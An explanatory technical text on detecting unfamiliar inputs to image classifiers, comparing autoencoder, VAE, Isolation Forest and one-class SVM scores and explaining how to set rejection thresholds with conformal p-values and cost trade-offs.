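| Reconstruction error | – | 0.617, 0.709 | 0.653, 0.730 |

Nearest neighbors beat the Isolation Forest on autoencoder codes, as they did on classifiers' features. Compared with raw pixels, the plain autoencoder's codes raised the forest's AUROC by 0.05 but that of nearest neighbors by just over 0.01. Nearest neighbors on raw pixels still beat the forest on codes. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the forest on the plain autoencoder's codes missed 93% of the unusual Mars images and 82% of the odd galaxies.

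The Isolation Forest on the codes did no better than reconstruction error on Mars images and about as well on galaxies. *Hybrid Quantum-Classical Autoencoders for Unsupervised Network Intrusion Detection* (Rasyidi, Alhussein and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on network traffic, using many autoencoders that included a simulated quantum layer. Reconstruction error averaged an AUROC of 0.904, and an Isolation Forest on the codes averaged 0.828. The network traffic results may not carry over to images, but they give no reason to expect much from the forest.

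The variational autoencoder (VAE) in the last column treats the code as uncertain. For each number in the code, its encoder outputs a mean μ and a spread σ, and the decoder receives a random draw from that range. The training loss has an extra term:

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + (β/2) Σ (μ*ⱼ*² + σ*ⱼ*² − 1 − ln σ*ⱼ*²)

Here *x̂* is the copy, the sum runs over the numbers in the code, and the constant β weights the extra term. This term is zero when every mean is 0 and every spread is 1, so it pulls the codes of all images toward one round, bell-shaped cloud. Decoding a random point from this cloud gives a plausible new image.

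A round cloud of codes is less helpful for detection. Ascarate and colleagues point out that in many dimensions, nearly all of its points lie at about the same distance from the center and in directions almost at right angles to one another. With 256 dimensions, the distance from the center is about √256 = 16, and two random points are about 23 apart. If almost all distances are similar, the distance to the nearest training codes carries little information.

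They changed the extra term so that the training codes gather in one small region instead. Nearest neighbors then reached AUROCs of 0.764 on Mars and 0.789 on galaxies, the best in their comparison. The miss rates improved less, and on galaxies the new method missed 80%, compared with 72% for nearest neighbors on the plain autoencoder's codes.

A second version uses class labels to give each class its own region. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data, it reached an AUROC of 0.895 and missed 23% of the unfamiliar images. Ascarate and colleagues cite published figures of 0.879 and 58% for nearest neighbors on a classifier's features. When they tested pairs of similar ImageNet classes, such as garbage trucks and moving vans or golf balls and tennis balls, the AUROC fell to 0.683 and the miss rate rose to 79%.

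Without unfamiliar images to test on, it is hard to decide how tightly a VAE should constrain its codes. Senellart, Solal and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the reconstruction-detection trade-off in VAE-based unsupervised anomaly detection*, found that tighter constraints improved detection but produced worse copies. Developers often choose the settings with the lowest reconstruction error on familiar images, so they may end up with a worse detector. In the same paper, a variant called the Sparse VAE improved detection and still produced good copies.

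The arrangement of the code matters too. *Optimizing Latent Dimension Allocation in Hierarchical VAEs* (2025) trained VAEs with three levels of codes on small pictures of clothes and tested them on MNIST digits. Every model had 32 code numbers in total, but the AUROC varied from 0.914 to 0.948 depending on how those numbers were divided among the levels. *Testing the Test* (2026) reports from experiments on pixels and VAE codes that the ranking can even reverse for some choices of familiar and unfamiliar classes.

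### Combining position and error

Unusual codes and high reconstruction errors tend to flag different inputs. *A Quest for Changing-State AGNs* (2026) applied both methods to light curves, which record how an astronomical object's brightness changes over time. It flagged the most unusual 0.5% of objects (4,362) once with an Isolation Forest on VAE codes and once by reconstruction error. Only 220 objects were on both lists. Two unrelated scores would share about 22, so these two are related, but the overlap is still only about 5% of each list.

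Perera and Patel use the digit 1 to show how the scores can complement each other. They trained an autoencoder with a two-number code on images of 1 and drew an SVDD boundary around the resulting codes. When they encoded the other digits, many landed inside the boundary. The encoder gives every image a code, and its training doesn't keep other digits out of the region that the 1s occupy.

The decoder exposes many of these digits. It has only learned to draw 1s, so a code inside the region tends to come back as a 1. If the original was an 8, it differs from its copy in many pixels. Most of the 1s had errors between 0 and 0.2, while the other digits inside the boundary generally had higher ones. Some other digits also had errors below 0.2, but a detector can still reject those whose codes lie outside the boundary. The combined test has four possible outcomes:

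| | Low reconstruction error | High reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| Code inside the boundary | Accept | Reject because of the error |
| Code outside the boundary | Reject because of the position | Reject for both reasons |

An unfamiliar image is accepted only if it passes both tests, one on the position of its code and one on its reconstruction error. Bouman and Heskes's mixture of 0 and 1 might pass both, because its code lies where the two digits' codes meet and its error is tiny. Their other artificial image also has a tiny error, but its code is far enough from the training codes that a position test would have a good chance of rejecting it.

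Perera and Patel's full method combines the two tests. It appends *k* copies of the reconstruction error to the *k* numbers of the code, so that the error counts as much as the whole code when SVDD measures distances. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish these lists of 2*k* numbers from random samples from a round Gaussian distribution, and the encoder learns to make the two hard to distinguish. The lists for familiar images therefore form a round cloud, which a sphere can enclose without much empty space.

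On CIFAR-10, with one familiar class at a time, the average AUROCs were:

| Outlier score | Without discriminator | With discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0.626 | 0.634 |
| SVDD on the code | 0.636 | 0.686 |
| SVDD on code and error | Not reported | 0.706 |

Reshaping the codes raised SVDD's AUROC by 0.05, and adding the error raised it by another 0.02. On MNIST, the full method averaged 0.971, against 0.902 for SVDD on the codes of an ordinary autoencoder. The gain was largest for the digit 5, from 0.758 to 0.963. For the digit 1, SVDD on the ordinary codes scored 0.993 and the full method 0.988, so the illustration with a two-number code probably exaggerates the problem for that digit.

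A simpler combination came earlier, from Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*. They add up the two scores after putting them on a common scale:

score(*x*) = *d*(*x*)/*s*₁ + *e*(*x*)/*s*₂

Here *d*(*x*) is the Mahalanobis distance from the image's code to the mean of the training codes, and *e*(*x*) is the reconstruction error. The constants *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard deviations of *d*(*x*) and *e*(*x*) over held-out familiar images, so computing them requires no unfamiliar images.

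Denouden and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder on each MNIST digit and treated the other nine digits as unfamiliar. In their main comparison, the combined score had a higher AUROC than reconstruction error for eight of the ten digits, and the average rose from 0.92 to 0.93. The largest loss was for the digit 5, where the AUROC fell from 0.920 to 0.802. However, for most digits this comparison uses the code length that suits reconstruction error best, which hides much of the benefit. The AUROCs for two of the digits show how much the length matters:

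| Numbers in the code | Digit 2, error | Digit 2, combined | Digit 5, error | Digit 5, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.872 | 0.820 | 0.920 | 0.802 |
| 8 | 0.810 | 0.929 | 0.855 | 0.911 |
| 64 | 0.696 | 0.937 | 0.790 | 0.942 |
| 256 | 0.699 | 0.787 | 0.777 | 0.778 |
| 798 | 0.652 | 0.599 | 0.731 | 0.635 |

As the code gets longer, the autoencoder copies unfamiliar digits better, so reconstruction error becomes less useful. With 64 numbers in the code, combining the error with the code's position more than makes up for this. With 798 numbers, slightly more than the number of pixels in a digit image, the combined score is worse than the error alone. A developer without unfamiliar images can't compare code lengths this way, but the combined score did well at every length from 8 to 64 for both digits, so choosing a length takes less care than it does for reconstruction error alone.

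These experiments use a single digit as the familiar data. With many classes, a single mean for all the codes could fail in the same way as a single mean for all of a classifier's features. *Enclosing Prototypical Variational Autoencoder for Explainable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) builds the classifier into a VAE. It reports that the reconstruction error helps identify unfamiliar images that land in the accepted region and get an overconfident label.

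### Rebuilding the classifier's features

Zhou's autoencoder never sees the pixels. It compresses and rebuilds the features from a classifier's last hidden layer, so it doesn't have to reproduce details that have nothing to do with the classes. The method has four steps:

1. Freeze the trained classifier and record the feature vector *v* of each training image.
2. Train a new linear layer to turn *v* into one number per class, and apply a softmax. These two operations are the encoder.
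3. Train one small decoder to rebuild *v* from the class numbers, and another to rebuild the class numbers from the softmax probabilities.
4. For a new image, combine the errors of both decoders with the highest probability.

The first decoder in effect predicts which features normally accompany a given set of class scores. An airplane might get the same scores as a cat, but if its other features differ from a cat's, the decoder will predict them badly.

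The ordinary squared error fails at this task. Classifiers tend to produce smaller features for unfamiliar images, and Zhou shows that smaller features tend to have smaller errors. The method therefore divides the error by the length of the feature vector:

relative error = ‖*v* − *v̂*‖ / ‖*v*‖

where *v̂* is the rebuilt vector. A familiar image with features of length 10 and an error of 2 has a relative error of 0.2. An unfamiliar one with length 2 and an error of 1 has a relative error of 0.5, although its absolute error is smaller.

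With the sign turned so that higher means more unusual, the final score is

score(*v*) = 1 − Φ(*p*) Ψ(*e*₁) Ψ(*e*₂)

Here *p* is the highest probability, and *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the two decoders' relative errors. Φ(*p*) estimates the share of familiar images whose highest probability is below *p*, and Ψ(*e*) the share whose error is above *e*. Suppose half of the familiar images have a lower probability than the new image, 10% have a larger first error and 20% have a larger second error. The product is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.01, and the outlier score is 0.99. Zhou estimates the shares by fitting normal distributions to 2,000 held-out familiar images, then widens the distributions so that the score changes more gradually.

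Zhou built the method in stages, starting from an existing image autoencoder. The table shows some of these stages, with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, patches cut from TinyImageNet as the unfamiliar data, and a Wide-ResNet (a residual network with many channels per layer) as the classifier.

| What the autoencoder rebuilds | AUROC | Miss rate at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels, absolute error | 0.892 | 42.0% |
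| Features, absolute error | 0.367 | 99.5% |
| Features, relative error | 0.986 | 5.9% |
| Full method | 0.994 | 1.5% |

The paper's abstract gives a miss rate of 0.2% for this pair of datasets. That figure comes from a version without the widened distributions, for which Zhou reports an AUROC of 0.913. The two numbers can't both be right, because a test that accepts 95% of familiar images and misses 0.2% of unfamiliar ones must have an AUROC of at least 0.95 × 0.998, or about 0.948. The figures for the full method don't conflict in this way.

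Across five unfamiliar collections, the full method missed 1.5% to 9.0% of the images with the Wide-ResNet and 7.8% to 18.0% with a DenseNet. The collections include the shrunken TinyImageNet and LSUN sets, which have resizing artifacts, and Zhou didn't test CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, so the results don't show how well the method recognizes new objects in similar photographs.

Zhou also trained the classifiers without weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, to make them more confident on familiar images. This reduced the DenseNet's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 77% to 72%. With weight decay, the DenseNet's AUROC was at most about 0.03 lower, so a developer who already has an ordinary classifier needn't give up that accuracy.

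### What each network leaves out

An image autoencoder keeps what affects many pixels, such as the background, the lighting and the main shapes, because small details contribute little to its average error. Suppose a 64 × 64 gray image, with pixel values from 0 to 1, contains an unfamiliar 5 × 5-pixel mark. If the reconstruction omits the mark and each of those pixels is off by 0.5, the average squared error rises by 0.0015. That is less than the 0.0025 added by an ordinary blur that changes every pixel by 0.05.

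Training an autoencoder to rebuild pixels also doesn't encourage it to give similar codes to different images of the same class, such as a white cat on grass and a black cat on a sofa. In their survey of one-class methods, Perera, Oza and Patel ask for features that are compact (similar for images of one class) and descriptive (different for different classes). They expect an autoencoder's features to be descriptive, but its training doesn't encourage them to be compact.

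An image autoencoder is likely to miss a new object whose colors and layout resemble those of familiar images. When Perera and Patel trained their method on CIFAR-10 birds, most of the images it wrongly accepted showed greenery.

A classifier learns to give the two cats similar features and to ignore the grass and the sofa. It may also discard signs of something new, as the last layer of the chest X-ray classifier apparently did with pacemakers. An image autoencoder should be more likely to represent a large pacemaker, because the device changes many pixels. But the autoencoder may also reconstruct the pacemaker well enough to keep the error low.

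Zhou's autoencoder can't recover information the classifier has discarded. If two images have the same features, they get the same score, even if only one of them shows a pacemaker. To cover both kinds of failure, a developer would have to train a separate image autoencoder and run it alongside the classifier on every image.

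## How is a threshold set by discarding part of the training data?

A one-class model gives each image a score, and the developer must decide which scores are too high. Without unfamiliar images for comparison, the developer usually sets the threshold so that a small share of the familiar images, called the discard fraction, scores above it. Suppose 19 of 20 familiar images score between 0.35 and 0.52 and the last one scores 0.61. A discard fraction of 5% puts the threshold at 0.52, and the system rejects every image with a higher score.

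Rasyidi and colleagues used this rule for their network-traffic autoencoders, setting the threshold at the 95th percentile of reconstruction errors on normal training data. The discard fraction determines roughly how many familiar inputs the system will reject, but not how many unfamiliar ones it will catch.

### Two reasons to discard familiar data

Some of the training images may be bad examples, such as blank frames or photographs filed under the wrong class. The discard fraction is then an estimate of their share of the training data, which a developer can get by checking a random sample by hand. In scikit-learn's example for Isolation Forest, 40 of the 280 points are outliers, so the matching fraction would be about 14%.

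A developer may also discard part of a clean dataset, because a boundary around every training image has to reach the oddest one. If 95% of the images lie within a distance of 30 from the center and the oddest lies at 80, a boundary that includes them all also accepts any unfamiliar image up to a distance of 80. Moving the boundary in to 30 excludes many of those unfamiliar images but results in a 5% false-alarm rate.

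The two reasons for discarding training images, to remove bad ones and to set the false-alarm rate, can interfere with each other. Suppose 20 of 1,000 images are bad and have the highest scores. Discarding 5% of the images removes these 20 and only 30 of the 980 good ones, so the false-alarm rate for good images is 3.1% instead of 5%. To reach 5%, the developer would have to discard 69 images. If the bad images have ordinary scores, discarding the highest-scoring 5% removes good images and keeps the bad ones.

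Moving the threshold also doesn't undo the effect of bad examples on the model. Rasyidi and colleagues warn that an autoencoder trained on data with enough attacks can learn to reconstruct them as if they were normal traffic. The attacks then get low reconstruction errors, and no reasonable threshold will catch them. The developer has to find the bad examples, remove them and fit the model again.

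### ν, contamination and quantiles

The one-class SVM takes the fraction as its setting ν, before fitting. By the theorem described earlier, at most a fraction ν of the training points lie outside the region, and at least a fraction ν are support vectors. Both bounds follow from the points' weights, which add up to 1. No weight can exceed 1/(ν*n*), where *n* is the number of training points, and every point outside the region has exactly this maximum weight. With 10,000 images and ν = 0.05, the maximum is 1/500. The weights of more than 500 images outside the region would therefore add up to more than 1, and the weights of fewer than 500 support vectors would add up to less than 1. As the training set grows, both fractions approach ν, provided that the data come from a smooth distribution and the SVM uses a suitable kernel, such as the Gaussian.

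scikit-learn's *sklearn.svm.OneClassSVM*, the documentation of an early version of the software, describes ν by the same two bounds and gives a default of 0.5. A developer who keeps that default allows the SVM to exclude up to half of the training images, and with a large training set it will exclude about half.

The theorem applies to training points, not to the new images on which false alarms occur. A new image of a familiar kind is like a training image that the developer left out of the fit. Leaving out a point with zero weight doesn't change the region, so the point still lies inside, but leaving out a support vector can shrink the region and put the point outside. The share of support vectors is therefore, on average, an upper limit on the false-alarm rate. If 5% of the training images lie outside and 12% are support vectors, the limit is 12%.

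Isolation Forest has a similar setting, called "contamination" in scikit-learn's *IsolationForest* and defined there as the proportion of outliers in the data. It can be any number above 0 and up to 0.5. Despite its name, the setting works the same way on clean data. In scikit-learn's source code (*_iforest.py*), the program first builds all the trees, then scores the training data and uses a percentile of those scores as the threshold. Changing the contamination from 1% to 10% therefore moves only the threshold and leaves the trees, scores and AUROC unchanged, whereas changing ν changes the shape of the SVM's region.

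If the developer doesn't choose a fraction, scikit-learn's isolation forest uses the setting "auto", which rejects every point with an outlier score above 0.5. This cutoff doesn't correspond to a fixed false-alarm rate, which is probably why the forest accepted every image in Diers and Pigorsch's CIFAR-100 test. Before version 0.22, the default was to reject 10% of the training data, so updating the library can greatly change the share that the same program rejects.

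A developer can avoid these differences by ignoring the built-in thresholds and using a quantile of the scores as the threshold, which works for any one-class model. For instance, Abdelzad and colleagues fitted their SVM with ν = 0.001, then set a separate threshold that rejected 5% of familiar images.

### Scores on the fitting data

A model often gives lower scores to the data it was fitted to than to new data of the same kind. The difference is most extreme with nearest neighbors, because each training image is its own nearest neighbor, at a distance of zero. A threshold set from these distances would be zero and would reject nearly every new image, so the developer has to exclude each image from its own neighbors.

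With the Mahalanobis distance, the problem is less obvious but can be just as serious. Suppose the features follow a single 512-dimensional Gaussian distribution, and the developer estimates its mean and covariance from 1,000 images. The average squared distance of these images is about 511, whatever their feature values. For new images from the same distribution, it is about 1,053, because the estimated covariance matrix fits random variation in the training sample as well as the real pattern. A threshold that rejects 5% of the training images would reject almost every new one. With 50,000 training images, the average is 512 for the training images and 517 for new ones, and the false-alarm rate is about 7% instead of 5%.

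An Isolation Forest has less of this problem when the training set is large. Each tree uses 256 images, so with 50,000 training images and 100 trees, each image appears in an average of about 0.5 trees. If the training set has 256 images or fewer, every tree uses all of them.

The classifier also adds a bias. It has learned to separate its training images, so their features may form tighter clusters than those of new images. The one-class model would then score the new images as more unusual, even if it had no bias toward its own training images. The developer should therefore set the threshold using familiar images that neither the classifier nor the one-class model was trained on.

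### The conformal rule

Conformal inference is a set of methods that turn the output of almost any model into a statement with a known error rate, by ranking new data among held-out data. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, apply it to one-class models. The developer fits the model on one part of the familiar data and scores *n* other familiar images. A new image *x* then gets the p-value

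*p*(*x*) = (1 + number of held-out images that score at least as high as *x*) / (*n* + 1)

The system rejects the image if *p*(*x*) is at most α, the target false-alarm rate. The probability that it rejects a familiar image is at most α. This guarantee holds for any number of held-out images and any data distribution, even if the one-class model is poor.

With 999 held-out images and a target of 5%, the system rejects an image if at most 49 held-out images score as high or higher, since (1 + 49)/1,000 = 0.05. The threshold is therefore the 950th smallest held-out score. If nothing distinguishes a new familiar image from the held-out ones, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,000 scores, so it has a 5% chance of ranking in the top 50 and being rejected.

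The added 1 hardly matters here, but it does with few images. With only 20, a plain quantile puts the threshold at the 19th smallest score, with one image (5%) above it. A new familiar image's score is equally likely to fall in any of 21 places among those 20 scores, and the image is rejected if its score falls in the top two, so the false-alarm rate averages 9.5%. The conformal rule puts the threshold at the highest of the 20 scores, which lowers the average rate to 4.8%.

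The argument assumes that the familiar images are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. New images from another camera or hospital break this assumption, even if they show only known classes, and so does a gradual change in the images over the years. A developer also breaks it by trying ten layers and keeping the one that looks best on the held-out images, because the choice depends on those images and not on future ones. To calculate the variation in the next step, Bates and colleagues also assume that the familiar images are independent. Photographs of the same skin lesion are not independent, so 999 photographs of 100 lesions contain less information than photographs of 999 separate lesions.

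### Luck in the held-out sample

The 5% is an average over all the held-out samples a developer might have drawn. A developer has only one, and if it happens to contain few odd images, the threshold will be too low and the system will keep rejecting too many familiar images.

Bates and colleagues cite an exact result for this variation, which holds when the scores have no ties. The realized false-alarm rate follows a beta distribution, a family of distributions between 0 and 1, with parameters *ℓ* and *n* + 1 − *ℓ*. Here *ℓ* is (*n* + 1)α, rounded down. With 999 images and a 5% target, *ℓ* is 50, and the standard deviation is

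√(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,001) ≈ 0.0069

or about 0.7 percentage points. In 95% of cases, the realized rate lies between about 3.7% and 6.4%. The table gives the standard deviation for other sample sizes, in percentage points.

| Held-out images | Threshold for a 5% target | Standard deviation | Threshold for a 1% target | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 95th smallest score | 2.2 | 99th (the highest) | 1.0 |
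| 999 | 950th | 0.7 | 990th | 0.3 |
| 9,999 | 9,500th | 0.2 | 9,900th | 0.1 |

Low targets need more images, because the threshold depends on the few that lie above it. With 99 images and a 1% target, the standard deviation of the actual rate is as large as the target. Bates and colleagues note that even with 1,600 images and a 1% target, the actual rate can quite possibly exceed 1.5%. The probability of this is about 3% under the beta distribution.

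A developer who needs more certainty can set the threshold higher. With 999 images, using the 959th smallest score instead of the 950th keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5% with just over 90% confidence. The average false-alarm rate is then 4.1%, but the system will miss somewhat more unfamiliar images.

This calculation is valid for one threshold chosen in advance. Bates and colleagues also derive looser limits that hold for all thresholds at once, so a developer can look at the scores before choosing. With 1,000 held-out images and 90% confidence, one version raises a p-value from 0.025 to 0.038. For an Isolation Forest on simulated data, they found that rejecting all scores above 0.5 would probably keep the false-alarm rate below 2.5%. Scikit-learn's automatic threshold would have been fairly lenient on that dataset, but the developer could not have known this without held-out scores.

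### A threshold for each class

A threshold with a false-alarm rate of 5% over all familiar images can reject some classes much more often than others. If the features of cats are more scattered than those of dogs, it might reject 9% of the cats and 1% of the dogs. In a skin clinic, the system might reject images of one condition far more often than images of another.

The developer can instead set a separate threshold for each class. The true class of a new image is unknown, so the system has to use the threshold for the class that the classifier assigns. The developer should therefore group the held-out images by assigned class too, so that a cat image classified as a dog counts toward the threshold for dogs.

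However, each class has fewer held-out images. If 999 images are spread over ten classes, each threshold depends on about 100 of them, and the standard deviation of a class's false-alarm rate rises to about 2.2 points. The errors partly cancel across classes, so the standard deviation of the overall rate is still about 0.7 points. If a class has fewer than 19 images, as could easily happen with a rare disease, the smallest possible p-value is above 5%, so the conformal rule never rejects an image that the classifier assigns to that class. The developer can merge such classes into one group with a common threshold.

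Separate thresholds treat the familiar classes equally, but they can also make it easier for unfamiliar images to pass as members of the most varied classes. If the classifier calls a fox a cat, the fox is judged by the cat threshold, which is high because the cats' features are scattered.

### Alarms from several layers

False alarms accumulate when an alarm from any one layer is enough for the detector to reject an image. With three layers that each reject 5% of familiar images independently, the detector rejects 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%, of them. In practice the layers process the same image one after another, and their alarms tend to coincide. The combined rate can range from 5%, if the alarms always coincide, to 15%, if they never do.

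The Bonferroni correction divides the target false-alarm rate by the number of tests. With three layers and a 5% target, each layer may reject 1.67% of familiar images, which keeps the total false-alarm rate at or below 5% however the alarms overlap. With 999 held-out images, the conformal rule sets each layer's threshold at the 984th smallest score, leaving 15 images above it. If the three layers always agree, the total rate is only 1.6%, which is lower than the developer wanted.

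Combining the layers before setting a single threshold avoids this loss. The developer can take the highest score, as Wang and colleagues did, or multiply p-values, as DROOD does, and then use the result as the outlier score in the conformal rule. If the p-values were computed from held-out images, the developer needs a new set of held-out images to set the final threshold.

Taking the threshold from a statistical table instead would be a mistake. The "temperature" of Krumpl and colleagues, −2 Σ ln *p*(*l*), is the same sum that Fisher's method uses to combine independent p-values. For 20 independent tests, the method rejects at the 5% level when the sum exceeds 55.8. If all 20 layers gave the same p-value, the sum would exceed 55.8 whenever that value was below 0.25, so the method would reject a quarter of all familiar images instead of the intended 5%. Krumpl and colleagues only divide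 the logits by the sum and don't use it for this test.

### Judging many images together

Bates and colleagues mainly wanted to test many new points at once while limiting the false discovery rate, the expected share of rejected points that are familiar. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of *m* new images and finds the largest *r* for which the *r*-th smallest is at most *r*α/*m*. It then rejects the *r* images with the smallest p-values. With five images, p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.03, 0.2 and 0.6, and α = 10%, the values of *r*α/*m* are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.1, so the procedure rejects the first three images.

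A conformal p-value is never smaller than 1/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of held-out images. This limits what the procedure can detect. With 999 held-out images, 1,000 new images and α = 10%, it rejects nothing unless at least ten of the new images have very small p-values, so it would accept a single unfamiliar image, however strange.

The p-values of different images are also slightly dependent, because they are all computed from the same held-out sample. The correlation between any two is only about 1/(*n* + 2), and Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still controls the false discovery rate, which is the average share of false alarms among the flagged images. But the small correlations add up in Fisher's method, which tests whether a batch contains any unfamiliar images. For a large batch three times the size of the held-out sample, it raises a false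 alarm 20.5% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

Bates and colleagues fitted Isolation Forests to seven tables of data, such as credit card payments and readings from a space shuttle. One test point in ten was an outlier. They set a limit of 20% on the false discovery rate and used a variant of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure that also estimates how many points are familiar. The average rate ranged from 2.5% to 20.2%, so it never clearly exceeded the limit. The rate was higher in unlucky samples, and its 90th percentile was close to 30% on two datasets. Their correction for unlucky samples brought that percentile down to about 20% or less on every dataset, but it also lowered the detection rate, by amounts that varied widely. Detection fell from 98.1% to 98.0% on the shuttle data and from 41.7% to 9.6% on handwritten digits described by 16 features.

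### Known false alarms, unknown misses

As Tax pointed out, familiar data can't be used to measure the miss rate. *Identify out-of-distribution samples*, a tutorial for the Python library DataEval, shows how much that rate can vary at the same discard fraction. It fits six detectors to 10,000 MNIST images of the digits 0 to 7, sets every threshold at the 95th percentile of the training scores, and tests each detector on 1,000 new images of those digits and 1,000 images of 8 and 9. Two of the detectors combine the reconstruction error with a density model of the latent codes, a mixture of three Gaussians.

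| Detector | False-alarm rate | Miss rate on 8 and 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbors, cosine distance | 4.8% | 63.0% |
| Nearest neighbors, straight-line distance | 4.2% | 78.2% |
| Autoencoder | 7.3% | 72.6% |
| Variational autoencoder | 6.1% | 95.2% |
| Autoencoder with density model | 5.7% | 83.7% |
| Variational autoencoder with density model | 5.3% | 85.1% |

The false-alarm rates are all fairly close to the 5% target. The plain autoencoder's rate of 7.3% is about three standard deviations above the target, too far to attribute to chance, and may be high because the threshold was set using training scores. The miss rates range from 63% to 95%. The variational autoencoder rejected a smaller share of the unfamiliar digits than of the familiar ones, even though its false-alarm rate was close to the target.

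These detectors are weak because the tutorial trains each network for only three passes through the data. The tutorial describes the nearest-neighbor features as a list of 64 numbers, but its printed output shows that the program used the eight logits. With the same thresholds, however, all six detectors caught roughly 86% or more of the CIFAR-10 photographs, which the tutorial had converted to small gray images. On digits rotated by 90 degrees, the detection rates ranged from about 5% to 87%. Discarding the same fraction of the training data can thus lead to almost any miss rate, even for a single detector.

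The seven datasets of Bates and colleagues show the same thing for Isolation Forest. Before the correction for unlucky samples, the forests detected 98% of the outliers in the shuttle data, 68% in the credit card data, about 1% in Cover, a table with ten features, and practically none in ALOI. The conformal guarantee applied equally to all of these datasets, because it would hold even for a model that scored every point at random. With a 5% target, such a model would reject 5% of both the familiar and the unfamiliar images. Guaranteeing a detection rate requires examples of the unfamiliar images.

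## What does stricter rejection cost?

A lower rejection threshold catches more unfamiliar images but also rejects more familiar ones. The number of familiar images rejected for each unfamiliar one caught depends on how well the outlier score separates the two groups and on the base rate, the share of unfamiliar images among all inputs. If only one image in a hundred is unfamiliar, most rejections can be false alarms even with a good detector.

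### Ten thousand images

Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, give a formula for coverage, the share of all inputs that the system answers. In the terms used here, it is

coverage = (1 − π)(1 − false-alarm rate) + π × miss rate

where π is the base rate. Suppose 10,000 images arrive, 100 of them unfamiliar, and the false-alarm rate is 5%. The system then rejects 495 of the 9,900 familiar images, whichever detector it uses.

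Detectors differ in how many of the 100 unfamiliar images they would catch. Abdelzad and colleagues' one-class SVM missed 7.93% of TinyImageNet images, so at that rate it would catch about 92. DeepIF, Li and colleagues' skin-lesion detector, caught 19.8% on average and would catch about 20. The two rates come from different datasets, so they illustrate a strong and a weak detector but don't show which method is better.

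With the SVM, 92 of 587 rejections (15.7%) are correct, compared with 20 of 515 (3.9%) with DeepIF. Rejecting images at random would give 1%. Coverage is almost the same (94.1% with the SVM and 94.9% with DeepIF), but the system answers 8 unfamiliar images with the SVM and 80 with DeepIF. DeepIF's detection rate also varied widely between diseases, from 27% for basal cell carcinomas to only 9% for common moles.

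The share of rejections that are correct rises quickly as unfamiliar images become more common. If 1,000 of the 10,000 images were unfamiliar, the same detectors at the same thresholds would each produce 450 false alarms, and 67% of the SVM's rejections and 31% of DeepIF's would be correct.

### The trade-off curve

If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images follow two bell curves of equal width, we can estimate what happens at other thresholds. For DeepIF, this assumption and the detection rate of 19.8% give an AUROC of 0.71, which matches the published figure. The table shows the estimates for both detectors, again with 100 unfamiliar images among 10,000. Only the 5% row uses measured miss rates.

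| Discard fraction | Familiar images rejected | Unfamiliar images caught (SVM, DeepIF) | Coverage (SVM, DeepIF) | Correct rejections (SVM, DeepIF) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 77, 6 | 98.2%, 98.9% | 44%, 6% |
| 5% | 495 | 92, 20 | 94.1%, 94.9% | 16%, 4% |
| 20% | 1,980 | 99, 48 | 79.2%, 79.7% | 5%, 2% |

As the threshold gets stricter, the SVM rejects more familiar images for each additional unfamiliar image it catches. Moving the threshold from 1% to 5% catches 15 more unfamiliar images but rejects 396 more familiar ones, or 26 for each unfamiliar image caught. Moving it from 5% to 20% catches 7 more unfamiliar images and rejects another 1,485 familiar ones, or more than 200 for each.

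The score determines which combinations of detection rate and coverage are possible, and the threshold only selects one of them. To catch 92 unfamiliar images, DeepIF would have to reject about 73% of the familiar ones. A developer who needs such a detector to have both a high detection rate and high coverage has to improve the features or the one-class model.

### Choosing a threshold by cost

If a developer can say how bad each mistake is, the best threshold is the one with the lowest expected cost per image:

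cost = (1 − π) × false-alarm rate × *C*₁ + π × miss rate × *C*₂

*C*₁ is the cost of rejecting a familiar image and *C*₂ the cost of answering an unfamiliar one. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the SVM is better than no detector if *C*₂/*C*₁ is more than 495/92, or about 5.4. At the same false-alarm rate, DeepIF is better than no detector only if the ratio is more than about 25.

The next table gives the total cost for the 10,000 images, counting each false alarm as 1.

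| Detector and cost of a miss | No rejection | 1% discarded | 5% discarded | 20% discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, 20 | 2,000 | 559 | 655 | 2,000 |
| DeepIF, 20 | 2,000 | 1,979 | 2,095 | 3,020 |
| SVM, 100 | 10,000 | 2,399 | 1,295 | 2,080 |
| DeepIF, 100 | 10,000 | 9,499 | 8,495 | 7,180 |

With a miss penalty of 20, a discard fraction of 1% is the best of the three for both detectors, and DeepIF hardly helps. With a penalty of 100, the best fraction is 5% for the SVM and 20% for DeepIF. The usual 5% is therefore only a convention, since the best fraction depends on the penalty and the detector.

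Losses are often hard to quantify. In *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023) point out that they may not even have the same units, such as a technician's time and a patient's health. They suggest setting limits on how many images the system accepts, then minimizing errors among the accepted familiar images. For example, the system might have to accept at least 70% of familiar images and at most 20% of unfamiliar ones.

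### Which familiar images are lost first

The cost formula treats all familiar images alike, but a single threshold doesn't reject them evenly across classes. A threshold that discards 5% of familiar images could reject every image in a class that makes up 1% of them. That class would account for only a fifth of the discarded images, and the overall false-alarm rate would look normal.

Rare classes are at particular risk of being wrongly rejected because a one-class model is trained on few examples of them. If a class supplies one training image in a thousand, an Isolation Forest that draws 256 images per tree will build more than three quarters of its trees without any image of that class. In those trees, a new image of the class is as unfamiliar as an image from a class outside the training set.

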